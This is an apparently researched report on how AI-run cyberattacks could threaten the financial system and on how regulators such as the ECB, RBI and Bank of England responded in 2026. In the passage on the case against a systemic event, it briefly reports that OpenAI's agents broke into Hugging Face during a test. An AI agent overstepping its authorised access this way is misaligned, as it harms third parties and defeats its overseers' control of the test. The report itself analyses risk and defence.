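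But Verizon's breach data, Anthropic's account data and CrowdStrike's 29-minute average all predate the April 2026 announcement of Mythos Preview. Crisanto and colleagues agree that AI mainly reduces the time and effort existing methods require, yet they consider Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into working exploits a step change. The later data from VulnCheck and Google cover only the first months after the announcement, when few people had access to the model.

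Guru and colleagues make the best argument that AI-run attacks differ in kind from conventional automated hacking. They say GTG-1002 stood out for how it chained steps together, which a count of techniques would miss even if such chaining became common. Munera reports that Verizon described VoidLink, a malware framework that an AI agent wrote in six days, as "a point of no return for automated threat development". VoidLink is weaker evidence, because writing malicious software is only one part of an attack.

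AI reduces the skilled human work each attack needs, though the techniques have changed little so far. Conventional scripts treat every victim alike, so adapting an attack to a particular victim took a skilled team, and criminals had to choose a few victims worth the expense. Many small lenders were probably not among them. If an AI agent can adapt to a lender's network for $1,000, or eventually for $50, criminals can afford to attack such lenders one by one.

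## Could AI-run attacks threaten the financial system as a whole?

An AI-run attack could plausibly threaten the financial system, most likely by hitting something that many firms share, such as software, a supplier or a payment system. There is no public evidence that any attack of this kind had done so by early December 2026. Earlier disruptions in which AI played no known part are the best guide to how the damage might spread.

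### Losses at one firm and systemic events

In a systemic event, disruption spreads from one firm to others and impairs services the economy needs, such as payments, lending or trading in government bonds. Suppose thieves take $10 million from Larkfield Savings, the imaginary lender. Its owners lose money and its insurer may too, but the theft isn't systemic if Larkfield's customers can still pay their rent and other banks still receive what Larkfield owes them. The Indian thefts hurt several lenders, but public reports don't describe a systemic event.

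The amount stolen is a poor measure of how much an attack threatens the financial system. An attacker who stops wages from arriving on payday, without stealing anything, may do the economy more harm than one who steals $100 million. The harm depends largely on how long the outage lasts and whether people have another way to pay.

Simultaneous failures are also much worse than the same number spread over time. Suppose each of 100 banks has a 1% chance of losing its systems on a given day. If the failures are unrelated, an average of one bank is down each day, and the chance that ten or more are down on the same day is less than one in a million. If all 100 depend on one supplier that fails on 1% of days, the average is the same, but all 100 banks are down together on one day in a hundred.

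*Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective*, a July 2026 report from the European Systemic Risk Board, calls a risk "systematic" when attackers hit many firms independently and "systemic" when the combined damage impairs the financial system. The board, which looks for threats to the whole EU financial system, thinks that enough separate attacks could add up to a systemic event.

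### One flaw in software that many firms use

An attacker who finds a flaw in a widely used program can try the same exploit on every firm that runs it, and AI agents could then continue the attack inside several of those firms at once. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), argues that the main danger to financial stability is this increase in scale rather than any new type of attack.

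Fixing a flaw can also help attackers for a while. A patch changes the faulty part of a program, so an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. The ESRB cites reports that frontier models can produce a working exploit in well under a day, though VulnCheck's figures suggest that such speed is not yet typical. A bank may need longer than that to test the patch, and if it skips the tests, the patch may crash a critical system.

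The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 was not an attack, but it showed how much damage a fault in one shared program can do. A faulty update to the company's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and staff at several banks could not log in. The ESRB cites estimates that the outage cost the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, more than $5 billion.

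Most exchanges and payment systems kept working, and fewer than 1% of Windows machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, the fault could not spread between machines, and engineers soon knew how to repair the crashed ones, though they often had to do it by hand. An attacker would not have withdrawn the update or explained the repair, so a malicious update could have caused a much longer disruption.

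### Failure of a common supplier

Many small banks pay another company to run their main systems. On 31 July 2024, after a ransomware attack on one such company, C-Edge Technologies, about 300 small Indian banks lost their connection to the country's retail payment systems.

The National Payments Corporation of India, which runs those systems, had disconnected C-Edge to keep the attack from reaching other banks. This contained the attack but caused the outage. The corporation reconnected C-Edge about a day later, after security checks. The 300 banks were mostly rural and cooperative lenders that handled roughly 0.5% of India's payments, so nearly all of the country's payments continued.

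Disconnecting the supplier would be a much harder choice if it served the largest banks. Doing so would stop a large share of the country's payments, but leaving the supplier connected might let the attack spread. If agents were running the attack, the operator might also have less time to decide.

The security company CloudSEK traced the C-Edge attack to a badly configured server at Brontoo, a smaller firm that worked with C-Edge. The ESRB warns that the registers in which EU financial firms list their technology suppliers may miss companies this far down the supply chain. An AI agent scanning the internet for badly configured servers could break into a small software firm without knowing who its clients are, and only then find a route to hundreds of banks.

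Adrian and colleagues add that many financial firms now depend on the same few providers of cloud services and AI models. A bank that relies on one of those models to detect intruders could lose part of its defence in the same outage that disables its other systems.

### An outage in payments or settlement

Banks use the payments they receive to make their own. Suppose a large bank normally receives $10 billion and pays out $10 billion over a day. If an attack stops it from sending money but not from receiving it, the money piles up there, and by midday other banks could together be $5 billion short. Some of them may delay their own payments, which would leave still more banks short.

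Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee modelled this process in a 2020 paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They estimated that if any one of the five most active US banks could not send payments for a day, the effects would reach 38% of the network on average. The payment data were real, but the result depends on other banks continuing to pay the stricken bank. In practice, they might notice the problem and stop.

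Something similar happened on a small scale in November 2023, when the ransomware gang LockBit attacked the US broker of ICBC, a Chinese bank and the world's largest by assets. With its systems down, the broker could not settle trades in US government bonds in the usual way, and for a time it owed $9 billion to BNY Mellon, the bank that settled its trades. The researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed to an unpatched Citrix NetScaler device as a possible way in. The hacker knaithe exploited a flaw in the same product in 2026.

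The damage stayed contained because ICBC sent its broker enough cash to repay BNY Mellon, a messenger carried settlement details across Manhattan on a USB stick, and clients sent some trades through other firms. The wider market kept working. An auction of US government bonds went badly the next day, but traders disagreed about whether the attack was to blame. A broker whose parent couldn't supply the cash might have been unable to pay, and hand delivery could hardly have kept trades settling if several large dealers had been knocked out at once.

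The shared settlement systems can fail too. Adrian and colleagues cite a technical fault that interrupted the Bank of England's system in 2023 and an outage of the euro area's system in February 2025 that delayed some wage and benefit payments. Neither was an attack, and both central banks restored their systems the same day. A longer outage would be harder to cope with. In a survey of 25 central banks, 92% said offline ways to pay were unavailable or limited (Tronco, 2026, *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat*).

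### Corrupted records

A bank may take much longer to notice altered records than an outage. Suppose an intruder changes balances in Larkfield's ledger for ten days. Each night's backup copies the false figures along with the true ones. When Larkfield finds out, it has to return to the last records it trusts and work out which payments since then were genuine. DFSA's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a paper from Dubai's financial regulator, accordingly counts completing unfinished work and reconciling the results as part of "trusted recovery".

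A software fault at the Bank of New York in November 1985 showed how bad records at one bank can become a problem for the market. The fault corrupted the bank's records of government bond trades, so the bank could still receive and pay for bonds but could not deliver them to buyers and collect payment. The Federal Reserve lent it more than $20 billion overnight, secured by the bank's assets, while engineers repaired the program.

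That loan was fairly safe because everyone knew the bank was sound and the cause was a mistake. After a deliberate attack, a central bank might have to lend against assets listed in records it had reason to doubt. Copies of those records held by other banks and settlement systems would help, since an intruder would have to alter them too.

AI agents could make false records more convincing because they can read a database and learn what its entries normally look like. Criminals already tamper with records to steal or to hide a theft, as the Indian thieves did when they deleted transaction records and changed payment details. But there is no public case of agents corrupting enough of a bank's ledger to stop the bank from operating.

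### Loss of confidence

Banks lend or invest most of their deposits, so even a sound bank can't repay all its customers at once. After Silicon Valley Bank announced losses on its bonds in March 2023, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, in one day. A cyberattack could start a similar run if customers doubted that their balances were correct or feared losing access to their money.

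Past cyberattacks have not threatened the financial system as a whole. A 2024 IMF review found only modest withdrawals from smaller US banks after cyberattacks. Deposit insurance gives most customers little reason to rush to withdraw their money, and a central bank can lend to a bank that is short of cash. Most Indian non-bank financial companies (NBFCs) don't take deposits at all, so a loss of confidence in them would more likely lead banks to refuse to renew the NBFCs' loans.

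Adrian and colleagues worry that AI-made disinformation could worsen a panic when markets are already under stress. This is most plausible in combination with a real attack. If one bank had really shut down, customers of other banks would find it hard to dismiss a fake video of their own bank's chief executive announcing the same thing.

### How four institutions judge the risk

The IMF, the ESRB, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the Bank of England all consider frontier AI a risk to financial stability, but their conclusions differ in strength. The first three published their analyses in June and July 2026, and the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) followed on 26 November.

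| Analysis | Evidence about AI | How the damage could spread | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adrian and colleagues, for the IMF | Hacking tests and faster intrusions | Shared technology, common suppliers and fraud | Cyber risk is now a core financial stability issue |
| ESRB | Hacking tests and developers' announcements | Common exposures, settlement systems and lost trust | Systemic cyber risk has risen structurally |
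| Aldasoro and colleagues, for the BIS | Hacking tests, attack costs and counts of flaws | Shared code, suppliers and connected infrastructure | The outcome depends on access to models, computing power and incentives |
| Bank of England | Better agents and open-weight models, and recent incidents with agents | Common technologies and providers | Cyber and operational risks are a more prominent threat |

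The BIS bulletin by Aldasoro and colleagues has the most data. It counts newly published critical vulnerabilities, those with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10. These rose from about seven a day in 2018–21 to ten a day in 2022–25, and to almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026. Monthly security fixes for the Firefox browser rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Both figures show that people are finding more flaws, but fixing a flaw helps defenders, and Aldasoro and colleagues warn that the vulnerability count also reflects a growing software industry.

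The number of attacks has also risen. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported over 200 nationally significant incidents in 2025, up from 89 in 2024, according to a speech by Liz Oakes, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. These figures cover the whole country, not just finance, and predate Mythos Preview.

The four institutions' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the IMF, ESRB and BIS analyses all draw on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The ESRB, for example, writes that the latest models can complete every step of an attack on AISI's simulated company network, while models from late 2025 completed 34% on average. But that network had no defenders, so the results, though informative about the models' abilities, provide very little evidence about whether a settlement system could contain an attack.

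To connect the two, the ESRB wrote three scenarios, which it calls hypothetical and to which it attaches no likelihoods:

- **Gradual erosion of trust.** Criminals use frontier models to rob small banks, non-bank firms and cryptocurrency companies. Most survive, but customers move their money to larger banks.
- **Espionage.** Foreign intelligence services use the models to hide inside large banks and financial authorities for a long time. Secrets leak, while the financial system keeps running.
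- **Disruption of core infrastructure.** A hostile state attacks payment and settlement systems, spreads disinformation at the same time and leaks its model to criminals. The damage is systemic.

The ESRB anticipated the Indian thefts fairly well in its first scenario, at least in the choice of victims. Only the third scenario ends in a systemic breakdown, and it does so because the ESRB assumes that the backup arrangements can't absorb the attack. That scenario is useful for looking for weak points, but it gives no reason to think such a breakdown is likely.

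The institutions disagree most clearly about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. The ESRB expects attackers to have a "decisive" advantage in the short to medium term, because banks must test changes, keep services running and wait for suppliers. It thinks defenders will probably benefit more in the long run. Aldasoro and colleagues write only that costs "may favour attackers", since a defender has to protect every system and an attacker needs one way in. They add that firms may search too little for flaws in shared software, because the firm that finds one pays for the search while other users get much of the benefit.

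The ESRB and the IMF also disagree about access to the best models. The ESRB is particularly concerned that European banks depend on American developers for tools to defend themselves. Adrian and colleagues expect the capabilities to spread, so they put less weight on controlling who has the tools and more on limiting how far an intruder can get. Open-weight models have improved since both documents were written, which supports the IMF's view that attackers will gain these capabilities but also gives European banks more alternatives.

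The Bank of England reports that heavily indebted hedge funds hold similar positions in government bonds across several countries, and that several weaknesses in the financial system could now cause trouble at the same time. An attack like the one on ICBC's broker would do more harm if it came when those funds were selling bonds in a hurry and needed dealers to buy them. The Bank also calls the UK system resilient, but it is describing how the system coped with this year's market swings, which did not test it against a large cyberattack.

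As chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks for the G20 countries, Andrew Bailey went further and called frontier AI's cyber risk the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system, according to Martin (2026) in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. Bailey is also governor of the Bank of England, so his warning is not fully independent of the Bank's.

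### The case against a systemic event

Thieves, including those who steal quietly from small lenders, need a working financial system to move what they steal, so they have every reason to keep it running. The people who robbed Spandana could not have moved the money if they had crashed the payment network.

This argument is convincing for thieves but weaker for other attackers. Ransomware gangs make money by stopping their victims' systems, and LockBit disrupted part of the bond market when it attacked ICBC's brokerage. A hostile state may want disruption for its own sake. In 2017, Russian military hackers aimed the NotPetya malware at Ukraine, and it spread to companies worldwide, causing roughly $10 billion in damage. An AI agent could also cause disruption that nobody wanted, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test.

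Delay can also protect the financial system. The operator of a settlement system can stay open late, exchanges can close, and banks can agree to wait for money. US stock exchanges closed for four trading days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Delay works less well when someone urgently needs the money, as with BNY Mellon's $9 billion claim. Reversing payments is harder than delaying them, because many systems treat a settled payment as final and thieves can empty an account within minutes.

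Large banks are also much better defended than the firms that AI-run attacks have robbed so far. They have security staff on duty day and night, divide their networks into separate parts and keep backup sites. Nobody has shown that an AI agent can get past all of these defenses to a payment system. But ICBC is a very large bank, and the attackers reached it through a modest foreign subsidiary. Eisenbach and colleagues found that interruptions starting at small banks, those with less than $10 billion in assets, could together impair a significant part of the US payment network.

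No AI-run attack is publicly known to have caused a systemic event. The ESRB notes that cyber incidents in finance have historically stayed local. The eight months without a disaster since Mythos Preview are weak evidence that the system is safe, because systemic events are rare anyway. The longer record is stronger evidence, because banks have faced skilled attackers for decades and every attack has been contained before it became a general crisis.

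But those responses relied on incidents coming one at a time. ICBC's US unit had a healthy parent, C-Edge's banks were a small part of the network, and CrowdStrike's engineers could give the outage their full attention. AI could let a small group attack many firms at once, which would make similar responses harder. A systemic event caused by ordinary thieves seems unlikely. A more realistic danger is a state or ransomware gang using AI agents against a major shared supplier, though the available evidence does not support a numerical estimate of the risk.

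### The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Banks use cryptography to keep messages secret and to create digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent an instruction and that nobody has changed it. Both depend on calculations that are easy for someone with the right key and impractical for anyone else.

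If an attacker could forge the digital signatures that banks rely on, even a careful recipient could mistake a false payment instruction for a genuine one. Every firm that used the same signature method would be exposed at once. Replacing the method would be harder than installing an ordinary patch, because both ends of a connection have to support the new one.

The announcement does not show that anyone can do this. According to the joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "aren't an immediate threat to the public". A mathematical weakness can make an attack much easier and still leave it impractical. To use invented numbers, suppose breaking a key should take 2<sup>128</sup> steps and a new method needs only 2<sup>100</sup>. The new method is about 270 million times faster, but a computer doing a billion billion steps a second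 would still need about 40,000 years. The companies have published neither their methods nor the names of the affected algorithms, so outsiders can't tell which bank systems use those algorithms or how close a practical attack is.

In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) reads the statement as a strong sign that cryptography will not suddenly collapse. Even so, the companies are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Post-quantum cryptography is designed to resist future quantum computers. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics.

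*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on the Monday of that week, Anthropic said its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on those encryption standards, which were built for the quantum era. Independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical, and Anthropic says it is unrelated to the weaknesses announced on 5 December. Banks still have good reason to switch to the standards, but they should expect to replace their cryptography again if AI keeps finding weaknesses. Replacing it would cost less in systems that let a bank change the encryption method without rebuilding everything around it.

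The switch also has costs and risks. PYMNTS's *Banks Face Up to $25 Billion Bill as AI Speeds Threat* (2026) reports that banks worldwide may have to spend up to $25 billion sooner than planned. A hurried change to the systems that exchange payments could also cause the kind of outage it is meant to prevent. The US National Security Agency's call for an immediate switch applied to national security systems, according to PYMNTS's *Federal Agencies Push Rapid Cybersecurity Upgrades Amid AI Advances* (2026), so it did not set a deadline for banks.

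Loss of secrecy is a more immediate problem than theft. *Is the U.S. Banking System Ready for a Post-Quantum Future?* (Meghji, 2026) argues that adversaries are already collecting encrypted financial traffic. They could store it and read it once they can break the encryption. Decrypting an old payment message would reveal who paid whom, but it would not move the money again. Messages that contain passwords or keys still in use would be more dangerous.

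The announcements affected confidence before anyone had reported an attack. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged, and a US official assured Caputo and colleagues that "Bank accounts are not being drained." Cryptocurrencies are especially sensitive to such news because anyone with a valid signature can move them and no bank can reverse the payment. Shares in cybersecurity companies soared that week, although several had fallen sharply when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Investors may have expected AI to replace those companies' products in April and to increase demand for them in December, so share prices are a poor measure of the danger to banks.

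## What have financial regulators said and required?

Financial regulators have mostly told banks to do what existing rules require, but faster. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, authorities around the world issued warnings and guidance but very few new binding rules. India issued the clearest new rulebook in November, but it covers payment companies and not the lenders that thieves had been stealing from.

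### Warnings, expectations and binding rules

A warning draws attention to a danger but doesn't require anyone to act. A supervisory expectation is a supervisor's view of how firms should meet existing rules. It isn't law, but the supervisor can ask a firm for proof, record a weakness and use its formal powers if the firm does nothing. A binding rule creates a legal duty, and a firm that breaks it may face a fine or limits on its business.

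Most of what financial regulators published in 2026 resembles a speech or a supervisory letter more than a rule. Suppose the supervisor of Larkfield Savings, the imaginary lender, is worried about flaws in web servers. It could warn in a speech that attackers now exploit such flaws within hours. It could write to Larkfield's chief executive that the bank should be able to patch its servers within days, then send examiners to check. Or it could adopt a rule that requires patching within 72 hours.

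### The first responses, April to June

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) was among the first to act. It sent an advisory to commercial banks on 27 April, 20 days after Anthropic's announcement, and another to non-bank payment operators on 1 June. According to KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI-ACT&RS* (2026), six clauses deal with defence against AI-accelerated attacks and 13 with firms' own use of AI.

The RBI told banks to assume that an intruder will get in, to patch critical and exposed systems faster, and to record and approve every decision to leave a flaw unpatched. It also asked for lists of the components in their software, so that banks can quickly check whether they use a faulty one. If a bank gives an AI agent access to its systems, the RBI wants it to treat the agent like a user with special privileges. The agent should have only the access it needs, pass through approval steps and leave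 a complete log.

The advisory set out an expectation, but a deadline soon followed. अंशु (2026) reported in *RBI AI cybersecurity guidelines* that banks had until the end of June to assess the threat, partly by using AI to test their own defences. KPMG's list of the firms covered omits NBFCs, the kind of lender that suffered most of the known thefts that autumn, although other RBI technology rules apply to the larger NBFCs.

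In Britain, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Treasury said in a joint statement on 15 May that current frontier models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost. They asked firms to fix more flaws, and fix them faster, keep track of the open-source software they use, and consider AI-enabled defences. They also said that boards should understand the risk well enough to decide how much to spend on it, and that firms should check whether they have suitable insurance.

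The statement ends with a note that it is "not intended to introduce new expectations". British rules already require banks to identify their important services and keep any disruption within limits set in advance. The statement gives no time limit for patching, but in June a group of British authorities and financial firms issued voluntary guidance in which they expect the time for fixing flaws to shrink from weeks to days and sometimes hours.

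The Federal Reserve asked less of banks, and its statements were closer to warnings than to expectations. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 4 June that frontier models had dramatically accelerated the discovery of flaws in critical infrastructure, including banking. Her recommendations, as Crisanto and colleagues summarise them, were mainly for supervisors, who should follow the technology, coordinate across government and talk to banks of all sizes. The Federal Reserve also wanted banks to keep the flexibility to adopt AI in ways that suit them.

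New York State's financial regulator published guidance on how to expose fewer systems to attack, detect intrusions and recover from them. A presidential order created a clearing house called Gold Eagle to coordinate the discovery and patching of flaws across critical infrastructure. The order also gives eligible banks more access to the government's security tools.

### The European letter and warning of July

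The European Central Bank (ECB) made the most concrete demand. On 7 July its chief supervisor wrote to the heads of the large euro-area banks that the ECB supervises directly. The letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), gave them until 31 October to submit an action plan with specific measures, resources, responsibilities and dates. The demand also covers the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks*).

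Buch asked banks to begin with systems reachable from the internet, to patch faster, to improve monitoring and to check their suppliers. Contracts with suppliers should allow for emergency fixes. Over the longer term, banks should replace outdated technology, divide their networks into separate parts and rehearse their response to harder cases, such as an attacker using zero-days to break into many systems at once. She also told them to promptly address the weaknesses that earlier inspections had found.

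The ECB's letter is a supervisory expectation backed by a binding law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). DORA has applied since January 2025 and requires financial firms in the EU to manage technology risk, report serious incidents, test their systems and control the risks from suppliers. A bank can argue with the ECB about the best way to speed up patching, but it must comply with DORA. *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes the letter as the most direct response in European banking supervision so far.

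Buch also gave banks some relief by postponing an annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027 and offering to consider changes to inspections case by case. AFME, a European banking trade body, had welcomed the prospect of such relief in *Frontier AI* (2026), a letter to the ECB in May, because it would free staff for urgent repairs.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) published its formal warning on the same day. Its General Board had raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June (ESRB, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system*, 2026). In the warning, the ESRB (2026) mostly addressed other authorities. It wanted them to reflect the threat in their supervision, make sure that bank boards take it seriously and see that payment and settlement systems are adequately protected.

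The ESRB's warning does not require banks to do anything. If the ESRB had issued a formal recommendation, EU law would have required the recipients to act on it or explain why they had not.

On 31 July, the EU's three supervisory authorities, for banking, securities markets and insurance, backed the warning and promised to clarify what they expected under existing rules (Regulation Tomorrow, *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions*, 2026). According to A&O Shearman's *ESAs statement on mitigating ICT risks from frontier AI models* (2026), they encouraged firms to look for vulnerabilities continuously and began questioning critical technology suppliers about their preparations. DORA lets the authorities oversee those suppliers directly instead of relying on what each bank can find out about its cloud provider.

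### Other jurisdictions

Most other authorities also chose letters, guidance and joint working groups. The table draws on the survey by Crisanto and colleagues, and the grades in the table's last column are the three defined above.

| Jurisdiction | What the authorities did | What they want from banks | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Two regulators wrote to firms in April and May, then published a checklist for boards in August | Patch faster, expose fewer systems and test whether key controls still work | Expectation |
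| Hong Kong | The monetary authority sent a circular in June and set up a task force | Review defences on the assumption that attacks come at machine speed, and improve recovery | Expectation |
| Japan | The financial regulator and central bank made a joint formal request and convened a public-private group | Take short-term measures, patch faster and prepare better for incidents | Expectation |
| Singapore | The monetary authority formed a task force with the banks' association | Share information and help develop guidance | Cooperation, with no new requirement |
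| Canada | The banking regulator published two risk bulletins | Give boards timely information on how faster attacks affect defence and recovery | Expectation |
| Germany | The regulator BaFin created a division for short, targeted inspections | Speed up patching | Expectation, with inspections to check |
| South Africa | The central bank wrote to the industry | Monitor continuously and involve the board | Expectation |
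| Spain | The central bank used its financial stability report | Check new software more carefully and respond faster to flaws | Warning |

Some of these measures could go beyond familiar advice. Hong Kong is developing a test of how well banks respond to and recover from attacks, which would show whether their plans work. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) asked organisations with early access to frontier models to share what they learned about defence, which could help smaller banks without that access.

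### The letter to the G20

Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, put frontier AI near the top of the international agenda in a letter he published on 31 August to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. His two previous letters focused on subjects such as the Middle East conflict and private credit, according to Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system*. The board coordinates national authorities but can't give orders to banks, so the letter is only a warning.

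Bailey asked financial firms to strengthen their response and recovery and to pay attention to the resilience of their main technology suppliers, according to the Financial Stability Board's (2026) summary. He wanted them to be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*), which means rebuilding on empty machines without trusting any software that an intruder might have altered. A bank that has only restored single programs may not know how long a complete rebuild would take.

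Andrew Bailey cautioned that faster patching could cause failures if testing and recovery do not keep up, according to FStech's *Andrew Bailey warns frontier AI could accelerate cyber threats*.

Bailey also urged governments to put safeguards on the release of advanced models. Seers reported his view that many countries have no system for managing such releases. Bank supervisors cannot fill that gap because their powers cover banks and some suppliers, but generally not the release of AI models.

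### Checks and new rules since September

In the autumn, regulators began to check whether banks had followed the advice. The thefts made this urgent in India. The RBI asked banks to prove they were complying with existing rules and to describe how they were preparing for AI-related risks, according to VCCircle's *RBI tightens cyber checks on lenders after spate of hacks* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. A consultant to large banks told Reuters that banks were behind in implementing the existing directives.

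The RBI also told banks to look for weaknesses in the APIs that connect them to non-bank lenders. In one case, two lenders in Mumbai lost about $2 million on 8 and 9 October through more than 700 instant transfers from their accounts at ICICI Bank. According to a police complaint, hackers had compromised the link that carried the lenders' loan payout instructions. Although a bank can't fix a customer's security, it can limit the instructions it accepts through such a link, so the RBI could help protect poorly defended lenders through the banks that make their payments.

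On 5 November, the RBI issued binding rules for non-bank payment operators, a group that includes card networks, payment aggregators and the corporation that runs India's retail payment systems. Kawale (2026), in *RBI tightens cyber oversight of non-bank payment firms amid AI vulnerabilities*, describes the main duties:

- Operators must have annual system audits and report attacks and outages within six hours of detecting them.
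- They must obtain the source code of critical applications they buy, or arrange for a third party to hold a copy in escrow.
- Developers must certify that applications are free of vulnerabilities.

An operator with the source code could search for flaws itself or repair a product whose maker had gone out of business. The certificate is less useful, because no developer can be sure that a program has no unknown flaws. At best, it shows that the developer looked for flaws and fixed the ones it found.

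The new rulebook revises the Reserve Bank of India's *Master Directions on Cyber Resilience and Digital Payment Security Controls* (2024). Large and medium operators must comply immediately, but the earlier version already applied to them from April 2025 and April 2026 respectively, according to KPMG's *Securing non-bank PSOs* (2024). Small operators still have until April 2028, a date the RBI set before Mythos Preview existed. The rules do not cover non-bank financial companies (NBFCs) that only make loans.

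Business Standard's *AI risks, Reserve Bank of India nudge spur a cybersecurity talent rush* (2026) reports that pressure from the Reserve Bank of India has led financial firms to hire security chiefs, but that skilled people are scarce. A small lender may struggle to recruit a security chief while larger banks are competing for the same candidates.

The ECB's annual review of banks found weaknesses in cybersecurity or other technology at 92% of lenders, and nearly three-quarters received poor scores (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). The scores are more worrying, because the 92% figure probably includes minor faults. Much of the review was probably complete before the banks submitted their action plans, so it doesn't evaluate those plans.

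Buch said on 7 December that the ECB was still assessing the plans and would share its findings with the banks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026). Outside suppliers were involved in about 20% of major cyber incidents at euro-area banks, so a plan that covers only a bank's own systems would miss a sizeable part of the risk.

Regulators are also paying more attention to the AI agents that banks and their customers use. *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in October that US and European supervisors were examining banks' AI agents and safeguards. In a speech, the RBI's deputy governor, Swaminathan J., asked how a bank could tell a payment the customer authorised from one an agent made with the customer's credentials but against their wishes (IANS, *Protect customers in era of agentic AI, RBI Dy Governor urges banks*,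 2026). He did not announce a rule on this.

No financial authority appears to have publicly fined a firm for failing to prepare for AI-run attacks. Supervisors often deal with weaknesses in private, so some banks may have received unpublished formal orders.

### Why regulators have not written AI-specific rules

Crisanto and colleagues compared the responses of 11 jurisdictions for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements. They found that authorities were speeding up existing rules on cyber risk and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep critical services running or restore them quickly) rather than creating separate regimes for AI attacks. Patching, access controls and backups remain the basis of defence, but monthly patching, once acceptable, may now be too slow.

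The survey does not include India, where most of the RBI's advisory concerns firms' own use of AI. India is only a partial exception, because those clauses do not cover AI used to attack a bank. Crisanto and colleagues also support some additions for banks that use agents, such as activity logs, human approval for important actions and a reliable way to stop an agent.

There is a good practical argument for relying on existing rules. A bank needs to patch the same servers whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent, and victims often cannot tell which one broke in. A rule that applied only to AI-run attacks would therefore be hard to follow and even harder to enforce.

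New rules also take a long time. The RBI announced its plan for payment operators in April 2022, published a draft in June 2023 and issued the final version in July 2024, with small operators exempt until 2028. AI models' hacking ability has been growing much faster than that, so a rule written around Mythos Preview could have been out of date before it took effect. A supervisor can send a letter within weeks and revise it when the models change.

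Extra rules would also take time from people who could be fixing flaws. Banks have an interest in making this argument, but the ECB accepted part of it when it postponed its questionnaire.

The ESRB warned that there is at present "no fully effective mitigation framework" for attacks that hit many firms at once. The three EU supervisory authorities called existing law a strong foundation. Both statements can be true, because DORA mostly covers how each firm protects itself, so many banks could comply and still fail together through shared software. The EU has a framework for authorities to coordinate during a major cyber incident, but the ESRB thinks the response must also involve AI developers, software makers and the volunteers who maintain open-source code. Financial regulators have little power over most of them.

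Vague expectations are also hard to enforce. Neither the British statement nor the ECB letter specifies how many days a bank has to install a critical patch, so a bank and its supervisor could disagree about whether the bank is fast enough. A fixed limit would be clearer, but it could push a bank into installing an untested patch. No authority has fully explained how it would judge a bank whose hurried patch brought down its payment system. The Institute of International Finance, an industry body that Crisanto and colleagues cite, wants regulators to accept more planned downtime as a sign of responsible security, which would remove one reason for banks to delay patching.

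Applying existing rules better is probably the right priority for large banks. The ECB's findings suggest that many of them do not yet meet existing standards, and a new law alone would not fix that. This approach works less well for small lenders, which the most detailed guidance may not cover, and for risks that no single firm can control. If supervisors keep finding the same weaknesses, they may need to use their formal powers more often, which they could do without new rules about AI.

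### Dependence on American AI models

Banks outside the United States learned in June 2026 that a foreign government could cut off their access to a frontier model at short notice. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and offered Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected defenders. On 12 June, the company disabled both models for all foreign users because of a US export-control order. According to Crisanto and colleagues, officials feared that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find software flaws.

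The US government later let about 100 vetted American organisations, including banks, use Mythos 5. Foreign users regained access on 1 July, after Anthropic added a safeguard that addressed the officials' concern. The interruption lasted 19 days.

A bank in Frankfurt that was halfway through checking its payment software with Fable 5 on 12 June would have had to stop or start again with another model, while an American competitor on the approved list could have continued with Mythos 5. Criminals using open-weight models would have been unaffected, although their models were weaker. No bank is publicly known to have suffered a break-in because of the interruption, but a longer one could do more damage.

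APRA calls this "sovereign access" risk, meaning that a foreign government's decision could disrupt a bank's critical work even if the supplier's technology was working normally. Unlike in an ordinary outage, the supplier may be unable to say when service will return, and a backup data centre does not help.

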